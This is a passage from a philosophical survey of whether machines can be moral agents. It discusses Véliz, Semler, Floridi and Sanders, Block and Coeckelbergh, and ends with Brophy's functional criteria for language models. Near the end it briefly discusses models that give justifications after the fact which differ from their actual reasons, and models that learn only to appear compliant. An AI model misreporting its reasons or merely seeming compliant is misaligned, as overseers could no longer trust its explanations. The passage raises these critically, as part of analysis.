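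The other objection applies even if the weapon does everything right. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare it with a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people he hates. Even if he kills only people the laws of war allow him to kill, his reasons are repugnant. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons at all, and they think an autonomous weapon resembles him. To take something as a reason, an agent must have something like a belief that it counts in favour of acting, or must at least have it in mind. They claim that artificial intelligence can do neither.

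They accept an odd consequence of this view. If engineers built a landmine that could recognise and spare children, the objection would apply to it but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the new one would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They regard the objection as a serious reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh, so they do not recommend keeping the old landmines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons either, so a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

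That reply concerns what armies should do. It does not address the claim that matters most for moral agency, that machines cannot have belief-like attitudes. If a future machine had such attitudes, the objection would no longer apply to it, so the objection would depend on technology after all. To avoid this, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser need a requirement that no computer could meet. They suggest that moral judgement may have a "phenomenal quality", meaning that making a moral judgement feels like something. In later work with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves claim outright that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

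### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, explains why feeling might be necessary for moral agency. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves just like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond our physical bodies. Véliz uses them to ask whether a creature without feelings could be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity and occasionally betray a friend, as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life or guilt at taking one. It could do good and harm, but the ability to do harm is not enough to make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm too.

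She thinks it could not, and that the same goes for algorithms, a word she uses more or less interchangeably with robots and AI. Algorithms resemble zombies in the tasks where they have replaced people, such as selecting job applicants. Her argument has three premises:

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent must care about what makes the act right or wrong, such as the suffering it would cause or prevent.
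2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.

If these are true, algorithms never act for moral reasons. A robot may offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but Véliz says the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot. It is only following an instruction, and it neither wants to relieve her arms nor knows what aching arms feel like. Véliz also describes algorithms that help for-profit colleges in the United States find customers by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The algorithms cannot resign or wonder whether it is right to prey on such people.

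Véliz concludes that algorithms lack autonomy in the senses that matter for morality. She goes through eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes and finds most of them irrelevant. Operating without help, for example, is no sign of moral agency, since a tornado can do that. She argues that the two relevant meanings, self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, both depend on feeling. If she is right, no machine can be what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, one that works out what is right without being conscious.

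However, the college algorithm lacks both flexibility and feeling, so the example cannot show which of the two it would need to be a moral agent. A zombie is a better test because it would behave exactly as people do, and some zombies would resign in protest and explain why. Véliz is more cautious about zombies at first. If a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz says only that it is "unclear" whether the zombie is responding to the reason the woman gave.

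Her firmer conclusion rests on the second premise. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without sentiments. When people consider an act that might injure someone, they remember what pain is like and flinch. They need not have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz also mentions psychopaths, who may be very intelligent and able to discuss morality but feel no remorse. Those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous towards others.

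All this is good evidence about how human beings come to care, but weaker evidence that nothing else could play the same role in a being built differently. Véliz has two replies to those who think that behaving like a moral agent is enough. The first is that a programmed machine pursues only a stand-in for morality. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and programmers will always forget some exceptions. Like the argument about rules, this reply applies to machines that follow lists of instructions, but much less clearly to systems that learn from examples.

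Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. For the same reason, she rejects Behdadi and Munthe's proposal to stop asking whether machines are moral agents and ask instead how far to include them in human practices that assume agency and responsibility. She thinks we have to know whether a machine is an agent, because if it is not, somebody else must answer for what it does. The danger is real and a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but the claim that they are could be true even if it were convenient for negligent companies. We could also blame both a machine and its makers, as we sometimes blame both a soldier and the officer who trained him.

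### A robot with everything except consciousness

Jen Semler, whose Oxford doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team trying to build a robotic moral agent. They can give it any capacity except consciousness, and she argues that they could succeed. She uses "moral agency" in much the same sense as Himma and Véliz, so her conclusion does not depend on a less demanding definition.

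Her argument depends on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience. A state is access conscious if its content is available to other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning. In people the two usually occur together. When a woman touches a hot stove, it hurts, and she can also use the information that the stove is hot to pull her hand away and warn her son. A zombie would have only access consciousness, so it would scream and pull its hand away but feel nothing.

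Semler agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness. A robot could hardly respond to a patient's shallow breathing if its sensor data never reached the part that made decisions. She denies that a moral agent also needs phenomenal consciousness, and tests this claim against action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

An intentional action normally involves a belief, a desire and an intention. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and relies on this belief when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. The main theories of belief don't require a feeling either. Depending on the theory, having a belief means representing the world in a certain way, behaving in certain patterns, or having a state with the right causes and effects.

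Desire is a harder case, because wanting something often feels like something. Semler favours the view that a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Thea, for example, may feel no longing when she wants a marker to write on the whiteboard. Semler objects to theories that define desire in terms of pleasure, because if satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire. As for intention, Ambre can intend to raise her arm without noticing the intention, and having a plan is a matter of working out means to an end.

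Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, though. A conscious person may have many beliefs that she does not feel, but that does not show that a being that felt nothing could have any beliefs, just as a city dweller's living without growing food does not show that everyone could. Semler's appeal to theories of belief helps her more, because a robot that met the conditions in those theories would have beliefs whether or not it was conscious. Her opponents would have to reject the theories or add something to them.

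### Moral concepts and reasons

Toddlers can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts. On her account, having a concept means being able to use it appropriately, perhaps in new combinations. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A moral agent should probably also be able to tell moral norms, such as not hitting a colleague, from mere conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to work.

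Pain is again the difficult concept. The National Humanities Center essay held that a robot that had never felt pain could not fully understand the word. Semler agrees that the robot's concept of pain would be incomplete, but she does not think moral agency requires a complete one. We think about other people's pain from the outside. A robot that could think about pain only in this way might still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

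Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from everything she touches. He says she can infer a great deal about colours but cannot grasp how a colour produces a mood, because the connection works through what it is like to see the colour. He thinks someone without moral emotions would also be unable to grasp what "morally wrong" means. Semler replies that the woman surely has *some* concept of red, and that she could learn that blue calms people and even find out how. That seems right about colour but less clearly right about wrongness, since Rodogno could say that an outsider learns only what people call wrong.

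Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. If Aleks has two ways home and the shorter one would injure a bystander, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the shorter route, and be able to change his decision accordingly. The third part means that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Semler argues that each part can happen without feeling. For example, Aleks might learn about the bystander from a phone call and decide without any emotion.

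Véliz holds that an agent must feel the pull of a reason in order to respond to it. Semler answers that people often do the right thing while feeling no pull, or a strong pull in the other direction. If we discovered that a woman had made a long series of careful moral decisions and that no feelings had influenced any of them, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Semler replies to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that if morality cannot be written down as rules, that is a problem with how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

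This is the strongest part of her case, because responsiveness is largely a matter of what an agent notices and what it would do if circumstances were different. If Véliz insisted that real responsiveness includes caring, she would be adding feeling to the definition, and she would still have to show why an agent that made the same distinctions and choices without feeling was not responding to reasons.

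### Understanding without having felt anything

Someone could follow moral reasons without understanding why they matter, as a clerk follows a manual. Semler describes what understanding adds using the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which does not include feeling. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but new case.

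Elisa Aaltola has argued that moral agency requires feeling. Psychopaths are good at working out what other people feel (cognitive empathy) but do not share those feelings (affective empathy). In her account, autistic people show the opposite pattern. Since she thinks psychopaths lack moral agency and autistic people do not, she concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler thinks psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason may be some other deficit, such as poor control over their own conduct.

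She also argues that people can often understand moral matters well beyond their own experience. Mel has been sad, but someone with depression could fairly resent being told that Mel therefore understands depression. We can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

Véliz can answer that Mel and the rest of us have at least felt something. Anyone who has had a toothache knows roughly what suffering is and can extend this knowledge to an octopus. Semler takes this reply seriously and concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness. But she thinks her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt a little pain should help so much.

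An argument that moral agency needs consciousness might begin with how each of us comes to know that pain is bad. A person with a toothache knows this without being told. A robot that has never felt anything can learn that people avoid pain and call it bad, but it has to take their word that they are right. Unlike ours, its knowledge that pain is bad would be second-hand. This may not disqualify it as a moral agent, because people take much of their morality on trust from others and still count as moral agents.

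### Motivation and the "true sense" of moral agency

An agent could understand morality perfectly and still have no motivation to act on it. People often help others partly because it feels good, or because they would feel guilty otherwise, so a robot without feelings might have no motive to help anyone. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If people sometimes do things simply because they are right, moral motivation does not require the prospect of pleasure. Kant's account of acting from duty supports the same conclusion.

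This does not fully answer Véliz, whose view comes from Hume and does not say that people act for the sake of pleasure. A compassionate nurse wants her patient to be better off, and her compassion may be what moves her even though she is not trying to relieve an unpleasant feeling of her own. Semler's other reply addresses this more directly. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, an unfeeling robot can desire that other people be well off and be moved by that desire. The disagreement is then about what a desire is.

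The remaining objection is that Semler has described a diluted kind of moral agency. Her critics might say that only *conscious* intentional acts count. She replies that they would have to explain why, and that their view might exclude things people do without conscious thought. A nurse who checks a drip out of habit while talking to a patient can still deserve credit for it.

Semler admits that she will not persuade those who put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Himma would presumably answer that it cannot be ashamed of what it did, and the victim might well want more than compensation. Semler says her argument either shows that an unfeeling robot could be a moral agent or at least shifts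 the burden of proof to those who deny it, and the second claim is easier to accept.

None of this implies that any actual machine is a moral agent. Semler argues in her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that existing AI systems, including language models, have no mental states and only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires. She submitted it in January 2025, so her conclusion may need revising for later systems. She also thinks that a moral agent without feelings might be unsuited to some roles. For example, people might have good reason to object to a robot judge that had never suffered. If only conscious beings can be wronged, such a robot would be a moral agent but not a moral patient.

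### Companies as a test case

Many philosophers accept that something can be a moral agent without being conscious. A company can break a promise and owe its customers compensation, and people blame it when it does wrong, yet it has no conscious experience. Semler cites a group of philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that companies are moral agents without holding that they are conscious. Courtenage relied on a similar view when he treated a company's policies and decision procedures as its intentions.

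One objection is that companies are made up of people who have feelings. When a court fines a company, its managers may be ashamed and its shareholders annoyed. Consciousness might therefore be necessary for a company's moral agency, even though only the members are conscious and the company itself is not.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose a hospital company will replace its morphine pumps only if they are faulty, the fault is dangerous and new ones are affordable. Three directors vote on each question separately. One thinks new pumps are not affordable, another that the fault is not dangerous, and the third that there is no fault. Each is therefore against replacing the pumps. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the company replaces them, for a set of reasons that no director fully accepts.

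Even so, conscious people cast all the votes. The example suggests that an agent's reasons need not be in any single conscious mind, but it does not show that there could be reasons with no conscious minds involved. To show that, we would have to replace the directors one by one with programs that voted the same way. Someone who thought the company was still a moral agent after the last replacement would already agree with Semler about robots, while Véliz would say it had stopped being one. Semler does not rest her case on companies. She thinks they may or may not be moral agents, but says that if they are not, their lack of consciousness is not the reason.

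Conscious designers don't seem to do for a robot what conscious directors do for a company, because directors take part in each decision, whereas designers are usually somewhere else when the robot acts. The human nurse who steers the robot from another room is much more like a director, but then she is the moral agent and the robot is her tool.

### Two kinds of input

Philosophers who think moral agency requires something inside the agent disagree about what that is. Himma and Véliz require felt experience. Johnson requires an intention, which could be a functional state if we drop her demand for a mysterious freedom. Semler argues that functional states are enough, and access consciousness is one of them, because it consists in what other processes can do with a piece of information. Floridi and Sanders's "mindless morality" adds conduct, which makes three candidates for what makes something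 a moral agent: conduct, functional states and felt experience.

Chakraborty uses "input" to cover both functional states and felt experience, and when he says that robots lack a conscience, he denies that they have either. But a robot might have one without the other. If researchers found a functional intention in a machine, they would have found part of what he calls input, and they might still not know whether the machine felt anything.

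In the morphine case, the rule table offers only outward conduct. The weighing program might also have inner attitudes, if it represents the man's pain as a reason to give the dose and the danger to his breathing as a stronger reason to refuse, then forms a plan to fetch the doctor and keeps to it. If it also understood why his breathing matters, Semler could say that it refused him for a moral reason. Véliz would say that it had no idea what pain is like, whereas the nurse in the other room does know and hates having to refuse him.

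## Accounts that judge an agent by its conduct alone

Semler would count an unfeeling robot as a moral agent only if it had beliefs, desires and intentions. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require less, arguing that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this approach "mind-less morality". They think we can find out whether something is a moral agent by watching what it does, before we ask about its mind. They do not deny that people have minds, or that a person's state of mind matters when we decide whether to blame her.

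### Levels of abstraction

The conclusions an observer can draw about a system depend on which of its features she considers. Floridi and Sanders call each of these features an observable, and the observer has to specify what values it can take. For a care robot, "dose given, in milligrams" could be one observable and "arm moving or still" another. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and it leaves out everything else about the system.

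They give the example of three people discussing an object that nobody names. Anne, a collector, mentions that it has had only one owner and has an anti-theft device. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed a replacement engine and worn leather. Carole, an economist, talks about its market value and the price of spare parts. The object is probably a car, and all three describe it correctly at different levels. One level may still be more informative than another or fit the data better, and the choice depends on what the description is for.

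At a very high level, an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings. An earthquake would qualify, so Floridi and Sanders add three conditions. They treat a system as something that has states and follows rules for moving from one state to another. At the chosen level of abstraction, an agent must have:

- interactivity, the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing its state;
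- autonomy, the ability to change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, the ability to change the rules by which its state changes.

A rock meets none of the three conditions, at least to someone who watches it for half a minute. A pendulum is autonomous, because it changes state without anyone touching it, but it does not respond to its surroundings. An ordinary thermostat responds but is not autonomous, because it switches only when the temperature changes. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) reject the theory in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, but they mention a program that reads job applicants' CVs as one that seems to meet all three conditions.

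### The nurse's level and the engineer's level

The same system can meet the conditions at one level and fail them at another. Floridi and Sanders show this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. If it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours, which makes those moves more likely. After enough games, Menace never loses.

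Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but over a long tournament they see Menace change the way it plays. At the level of the tournament, it is therefore adaptive and counts as an agent. Anyone who can look inside the boxes, however, will see that the operator always follows the same rules, drawing a bead from the matching box and adjusting the beads afterwards. Only the number of beads changes, and that is part of the machine's state, so at this level Menace is not adaptive and is not an agent.

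Whether the care robot counts as an agent can also depend on the level at which it is described. Suppose it visits the patient at seven each morning and he keeps sending it away because he wants to sleep. After six refusals it comes at half past eight instead. It also checks on him at night when nobody has called. To the nurses, the robot is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Its engineer sees a visiting time stored in memory and a line of code that makes the visit fifteen minutes later after each refusal. The refusals change the stored time but not the code, so at her level the robot fails the condition of adaptability. If she also treats the clock that triggers the night visits as part of the robot's surroundings, those visits are only responses to a stimulus, and the robot fails the condition of autonomy too.

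A robot that runs on a language model would usually fail in the same way. While the model is in use, its numerical parameters normally stay fixed, and only the text it is working on changes. Training does change the parameters, but by a procedure the developers set beforehand.

Floridi and Sanders think the user's level is appropriate for most modern software because users cannot see the code. But if the manufacturer published the code and a nurse learned to read it, the robot would no longer be an agent at her level, even though its behavior had not changed. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri object that moral agency should not depend on the level somebody chooses.

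A defender of the theory can reply that human agency also depends on the level of description. A neuroscientist who could observe every connection in a child's brain might find that the connections change according to fixed rules, and the child would not be adaptive at that level. Since human beings are our standard example of moral agents, we need a level at which they qualify, and some machines will qualify there too. But adults would also qualify at a level that included their intentions, and most machines might not. Floridi and Sanders therefore need a reason for leaving intentions out.

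### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, working in a hospital. Both record a patient's condition, decide how to adjust her surroundings, and revise their procedures based on which treatments succeeded or failed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer who knows only how interactive, autonomous and adaptive they are cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if H and W are alike in these respects, both are moral agents.

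The obvious objection is that an artificial agent does not mean to do anything. They reply that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, so an analysis should rest on what we can observe. They add that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would still treat human beings as sources of good and harm even if humans were zombies.

Some defenders of these accounts answer the objection that a machine is not free by saying that it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently. Many philosophers think people have no more freedom than this. But the answer assumes that the machine chooses, which is part of what their opponents deny. The defenders also point out that such machines are non-deterministic, but that isn't enough to make them free, since a lottery machine is non-deterministic too.

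### A moral threshold with numbers

Floridi and Sanders also propose a way to judge whether a moral agent is good or evil. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns another value, usually a number. People use their ethical judgement to set a tolerance, the highest value they will accept. The agent is good if the value for every action is within the tolerance, and evil if the value for any action exceeds it.

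In an invented example, a care robot may give a patient at most 10 mg of morphine at a time. Its log, based on the amount left in the syringe, records doses of 8, 10, 9, 12 and 7 mg. During the fourth, the flow sensor failed and the pump ran for too long. If f is the size of the dose and t is 10 mg, the fourth dose violates the threshold, and the robot is therefore evil.

This is a strange thing to call a robot with a broken sensor. If a nurse had given the same dose because the factory had mislabelled the vial, we would say she had made a terrible mistake through no fault of her own. Under the threshold, this robot is also judged the same as one that gave 12 mg in order to free the bed. A robot that gave five doses of 0 mg would count as good, however much pain the man was in.

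Choosing a better function easily fixes the problem of neglect. Floridi and Sanders imagine a hospital thermostat that monitors how patients are doing, and they would judge it by how far the patients' well-being is from the desired level. A care robot that withheld all pain relief would do badly on this measure.

They also allow for occasional mistakes. An email filter could be good if it wrongly sorted no more than a certain percentage of messages. For the care robot, f would be the share of doses so far that exceeded 10 mg. After each of the five doses, the share is 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and 20%. With a tolerance of 25%, the robot is now good. But f must never exceed the tolerance. If the sensor had failed during the first dose instead, the share would have been 100% after that dose and the robot would have been evil, even if it had given the same five doses in a different order. The hospital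 could avoid this by starting to count only after a trial period, but somebody would have to decide its length.

The choice of level matters here too. Suppose the faulty sensor had reported the fourth dose as 10 mg. An observer who saw only the sensor's readings would say that the robot had never broken the limit. Floridi and Sanders could fairly answer that the amount in the patient's blood is a better observable. But no such change makes the threshold depend on why the robot gave too much, unless the observables include something about its inner workings.

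In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders start from the traditional distinction between moral evil, which human agents produce, such as torture, and natural evil, such as floods. They argue that autonomous software has produced cases that fit neither category well. An overdose from a care robot might be one of them. Calling the robot evil in this sense means that harm came from it and doesn't imply malice.

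### Accountability without responsibility

The objection they take most seriously is that a moral agent must be open to praise and blame, and a machine is not. They agree that blaming software would be ridiculous, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states.

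Floridi and Sanders give the example of Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and killed him without knowing who he was. They say he is accountable for the death but not responsible for it. However, Oedipus could be responsible for other things, so his case does not show that there are moral agents that could never be responsible for anything. Their example of search-and-rescue dogs supports that claim better. A dog may find a child under the snow and save her life, but for the dog it is a game. Floridi and Sanders still count the dog as a moral agent because it is the source of something good.

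Many people would accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about the dog except the label "moral agent". Brey (2014) calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artefacts. On his account, a hospital could still study how the care robot, the sensor, the staffing and the ward's rules contributed to an overdose. The label "moral agent" could then be reserved for beings that can act for moral reasons. Floridi and Sanders might object that "moral factor" is too broad because it can also cover a slippery floor, whereas their three conditions pick out systems that act and learn.

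They think that if an artificial agent is accountable, we can censure it in ways that correspond to what societies do to people. Monitoring and modification (maintenance) would replace mild social disapproval, which aims to change someone's behaviour. Moving the agent to a disconnected part of the network would replace imprisonment, and deletion without a backup would replace the death penalty. They note that antivirus software already offers a similar choice between repairing, quarantining and deleting an infected file. They also think artificial agents could follow most of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics for human professionals, although it is hard to see how an arbitrary program could be expected to improve public understanding of computing.

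But to decide what to do with the robot, the hospital needs information that the threshold leaves out. If one sensor broke, a technician can replace it. If the software calculates doses wrongly, two hundred other robots may be about to make the same mistake, and disconnecting this one will not help their patients. Both faults could produce the same log, so the hospital would have to find out what happened inside the robot before it could sensibly censure it.

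Floridi and Sanders say that re-engineering a harmful program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks after a flood. That seems right, but it leaves very little moral content in the idea of censure. We correct rivers without thinking them accountable, so the robot must be accountable because it meets the three conditions, not because we correct it.

### Designers and trivial machines

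Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's, and ask whether an agent could change its own programming so much that the designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They think of the agent as running on a table. If the table cannot change, the designer can see that the agent is unlike a human being, and they conclude that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible. They hold that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can modify its whole table and has versions of learning and intentionality that satisfy Floridi and Sanders.

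Floridi and Sanders can accept the point about designers without giving up their theory, because they do not hold the machine responsible. The robot could be accountable for the overdose while its designer was responsible for it. For the same reason, Courtenage's argument that a designer's influence excuses a machine from responsibility does not count against their theory.

They are less convincing about the practical benefits of their view. Software comes from large teams, includes components bought from elsewhere, and changes over years of maintenance, so it can be very hard to find anyone at fault. They think it an advantage that we could stop looking for such a person and accept that the source of an evil is sometimes not human. But suppose the company that made the flow sensor knew it was unreliable and sold it anyway. Investigators who stopped once they had identified the robot as the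 source would never find this out, and the company would escape blame, which is the kind of evasion Véliz fears. The distinction between accountability and responsibility does not require investigators to stop there, but the company would probably prefer that they did.

Another complaint is that trivial devices count as moral agents under the theory. The email filter qualifies because it learns and because losing an important message is a harm. Floridi and Sanders also describe a version of Menace that serves as the opponent in a commercial noughts and crosses computer game. They say it would behave unethically if it kept losing after a reasonable learning period, since players would get bored and the game might fail in the market. Very few people would consider such poor play unethical.

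They answer that most things are not agents at any level, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, which nobody needs to hold accountable for anything. This example shows that the theory excludes some things, but it does not explain why an email filter should be in the same category as a nurse. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* makes the broader criticism that concepts from computer systems, such as interactivity and changes of state, are not enough to characterise moral agents.

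Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that such accounts confuse behaviour with action. A system that selects job applicants can treat some of them unfairly without any understanding of fairness. Like Johnson, they count this as behaviour, not action, because the system does not intend it. They therefore regard talk of the system's agency as only a metaphor. Floridi and Sanders would say that this assumes what they dispute. But they have redefined "moral agent" to mean roughly a learning system that can do good or harm, and their opponents could agree that some machines are moral agents in that sense. The remaining question is whether a machine could be praised or blamed, and Floridi and Sanders agree with their opponents that it could not.

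### Block's table machine

Someone might go further than they do and claim that a robot is a full moral agent, open to praise and blame, if it always behaves as a moral agent would. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known objection to this kind of view. Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument also applies to moral agency.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Nobody can type more than a finite number of characters in that time, so there are only finitely many possible conversations. Programmers go through them all and store every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. If the judge asks why it is wrong to frighten a child, she gets a thoughtful answer, and if she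 objects, she gets a good reply. But the machine only looks up its replies, and Block thinks that it has no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers.

A care robot could in principle run on an enormous version of the rule table, with an entry for every possible history of sights and sounds on the ward. It would refuse the morphine, comfort the man and apologise the next day if it had been too brusque. It would also seem to learn, since its replies would depend on everything that had happened so far. But it would not weigh the man's pain against the danger to his breathing, because somebody would have done that years earlier when writing the table.

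Nobody could build this machine. Even if the robot could distinguish only 1,000 situations each second (an invented and very low figure), a single minute would have 1,000⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, possible histories, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block can answer that an imaginary case is enough to refute the view that intelligence is simply a matter of conduct, because that view implies the machine would be intelligent however it worked.

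A defender of conduct accounts could exclude giant tables by requiring the robot to produce its replies more economically, but that is a requirement about the robot's inside. Alternatively, the defender could insist that the table machine is intelligent, as some philosophers are willing to say. But it is even harder to believe that such a machine deserves credit for its kindness.

Floridi and Sanders don't face this difficulty. They would count the table machine as an agent at the user's level but not at the engineer's, and they wouldn't praise or blame it at either level. Because such a machine is impossible, conduct can also be good evidence of what is inside a robot. If a robot handles thousands of unexpected situations well, we can be sure that it is not simply looking up complete histories, though we still don't know what it is doing instead.

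### Going by appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) that in practice, even with one another, "we have only appearance to go by". He starts from the problem of other minds. The usual account of moral agency requires freedom and consciousness, but we cannot look into another person's mind to check for them. We treat our colleagues and neighbours as responsible because of how they appear to us when we deal with them. Courts reconstruct what happened and try to imagine the defendant's point of view, but they cannot observe his free will at the moment of the crime either.

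He proposes treating robots the same way. We should ascribe virtual moral agency and virtual responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we expect of a moral agent. We may leave open what goes on inside it. The blame and punishment should be virtual too, so it would be enough for a robot to look unhappy when someone scolded it. But he doubts that punishing robots would do society much good, and suspects that it would make people less humane.

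Coeckelbergh agrees with Floridi and Sanders that we should stop searching for mental states, but he rejects their separation of agency from responsibility. He wants to begin from ordinary practice, in which people who see someone as a moral agent also hold them responsible. He also thinks Floridi and Sanders share a mistake with the philosophers they criticise, because both sides assume they can describe what an agent really is, whether in terms of minds or system states.

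In 2009 he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that people should go on blaming designers and users. That appearance is now easier to create. A robot that runs on a language model can explain why it refused the morphine and say that it is sorry about the pain. A manufacturer could add a sad expression at little cost, and might do so because people are less angry with a machine that looks sorry.

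Coeckelbergh partly answers this by saying that some perceptions are more adequate than others. A nurse who learned that the robot played the same apology for every complaint would see it differently. But her new perception seems more adequate because it is closer to the truth about the robot, and it is not clear what else he could mean by "adequate". His comparison with human beings is also weaker than it looks, because a colleague's behaviour is not our only evidence about her. She also has a brain and an upbringing much like our own. A robot may have no such brain or upbringing, and its makers may have designed it to give the impression we would be relying on.

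### Functional criteria for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, has the more limited aim of deciding when a language model is good enough to use in morally sensitive work. He assumes that such models are not moral agents and sets aside moral responsibility, which he says probably lies with designers, companies or regulators. He judges a system by whether its behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent.

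He argues that older standards were meant for programs whose rules engineers could read. A language model's decisions are spread over billions of numbers, so he thinks demanding full transparency is a mistake. He offers ten criteria instead. The model's behaviour should agree with widely accepted moral principles (moral concordance), take account of the particular situation (context sensitivity), and keep to a set of values despite biases in its training data (normative integrity). It should respect that people hold different moral views (metaethical awareness), withstand attempts to mislead it (resilience) and accept correction (corrigibility). He also asks for trustworthiness, partial transparency, the ability to work independently within ethical limits, and enough moral imagination to go beyond what it learned in training.

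Brophy applies the criteria to imagined dilemmas for a driverless public bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o already handled them impressively. This is modest evidence, because the model only wrote about driving the bus. He admits that several of the criteria are hard to measure in realistic conditions. He treats passing a moral Turing test, which tests whether machines can match human moral judgements, as a sign of competence and not of moral understanding.

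Brophy's treatment of explanations is the most debatable part of his account. As with Moor's test, the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones behind its decision. Brophy calls a good justification that the model constructs afterwards "sound confabulation" and thinks we should judge it by whether the reasons are good. Suppose the care robot says it refused the morphine because of the danger to the man's breathing, when it actually refused because he had mentioned that the doctor was away. The explanation is sound, but if the next patient doesn't mention the doctor, the robot may give him a fatal dose.

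So even a hospital that cares only about conduct has a reason to find out what produced it. The same worry applies to Kant's shopkeeper, whose honesty depended on his profits. Brophy himself warns that a model supervised by a rule-based program may learn only to appear compliant. Testing for his criteria of resilience and corrigibility would catch some of these cases, if the testers thought of the right situations to try.

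### All there is, or all we can go by

The claim that moral agency consists entirely of conduct is easy to confuse with the claim that conduct is all we can go by when we decide whether to treat something as a moral agent. Only the first implies that a robot that behaves like a moral agent in every circumstance is one. Doctors once had to diagnose malaria from the patient's fevers because they could not see the parasite, but the disease was more than the fevers, and some patients with similar fevers had something else.

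Block's machine counts against the claim that conduct is all there is, but not against the claim that conduct is all we can go by, because someone who could never open the machine might reasonably but wrongly believe that it was intelligent. Coeckelbergh makes only the second claim, and Brophy needs even less, since he thinks he already knows that the models are not moral agents. Floridi and Sanders make conduct sufficient for moral agency as they define it, but they defend leaving intentions out on the ground that we cannot be sure of observing them. That uncertainty justifies caution about intentions but gives us little reason to think that moral agency does not involve them.

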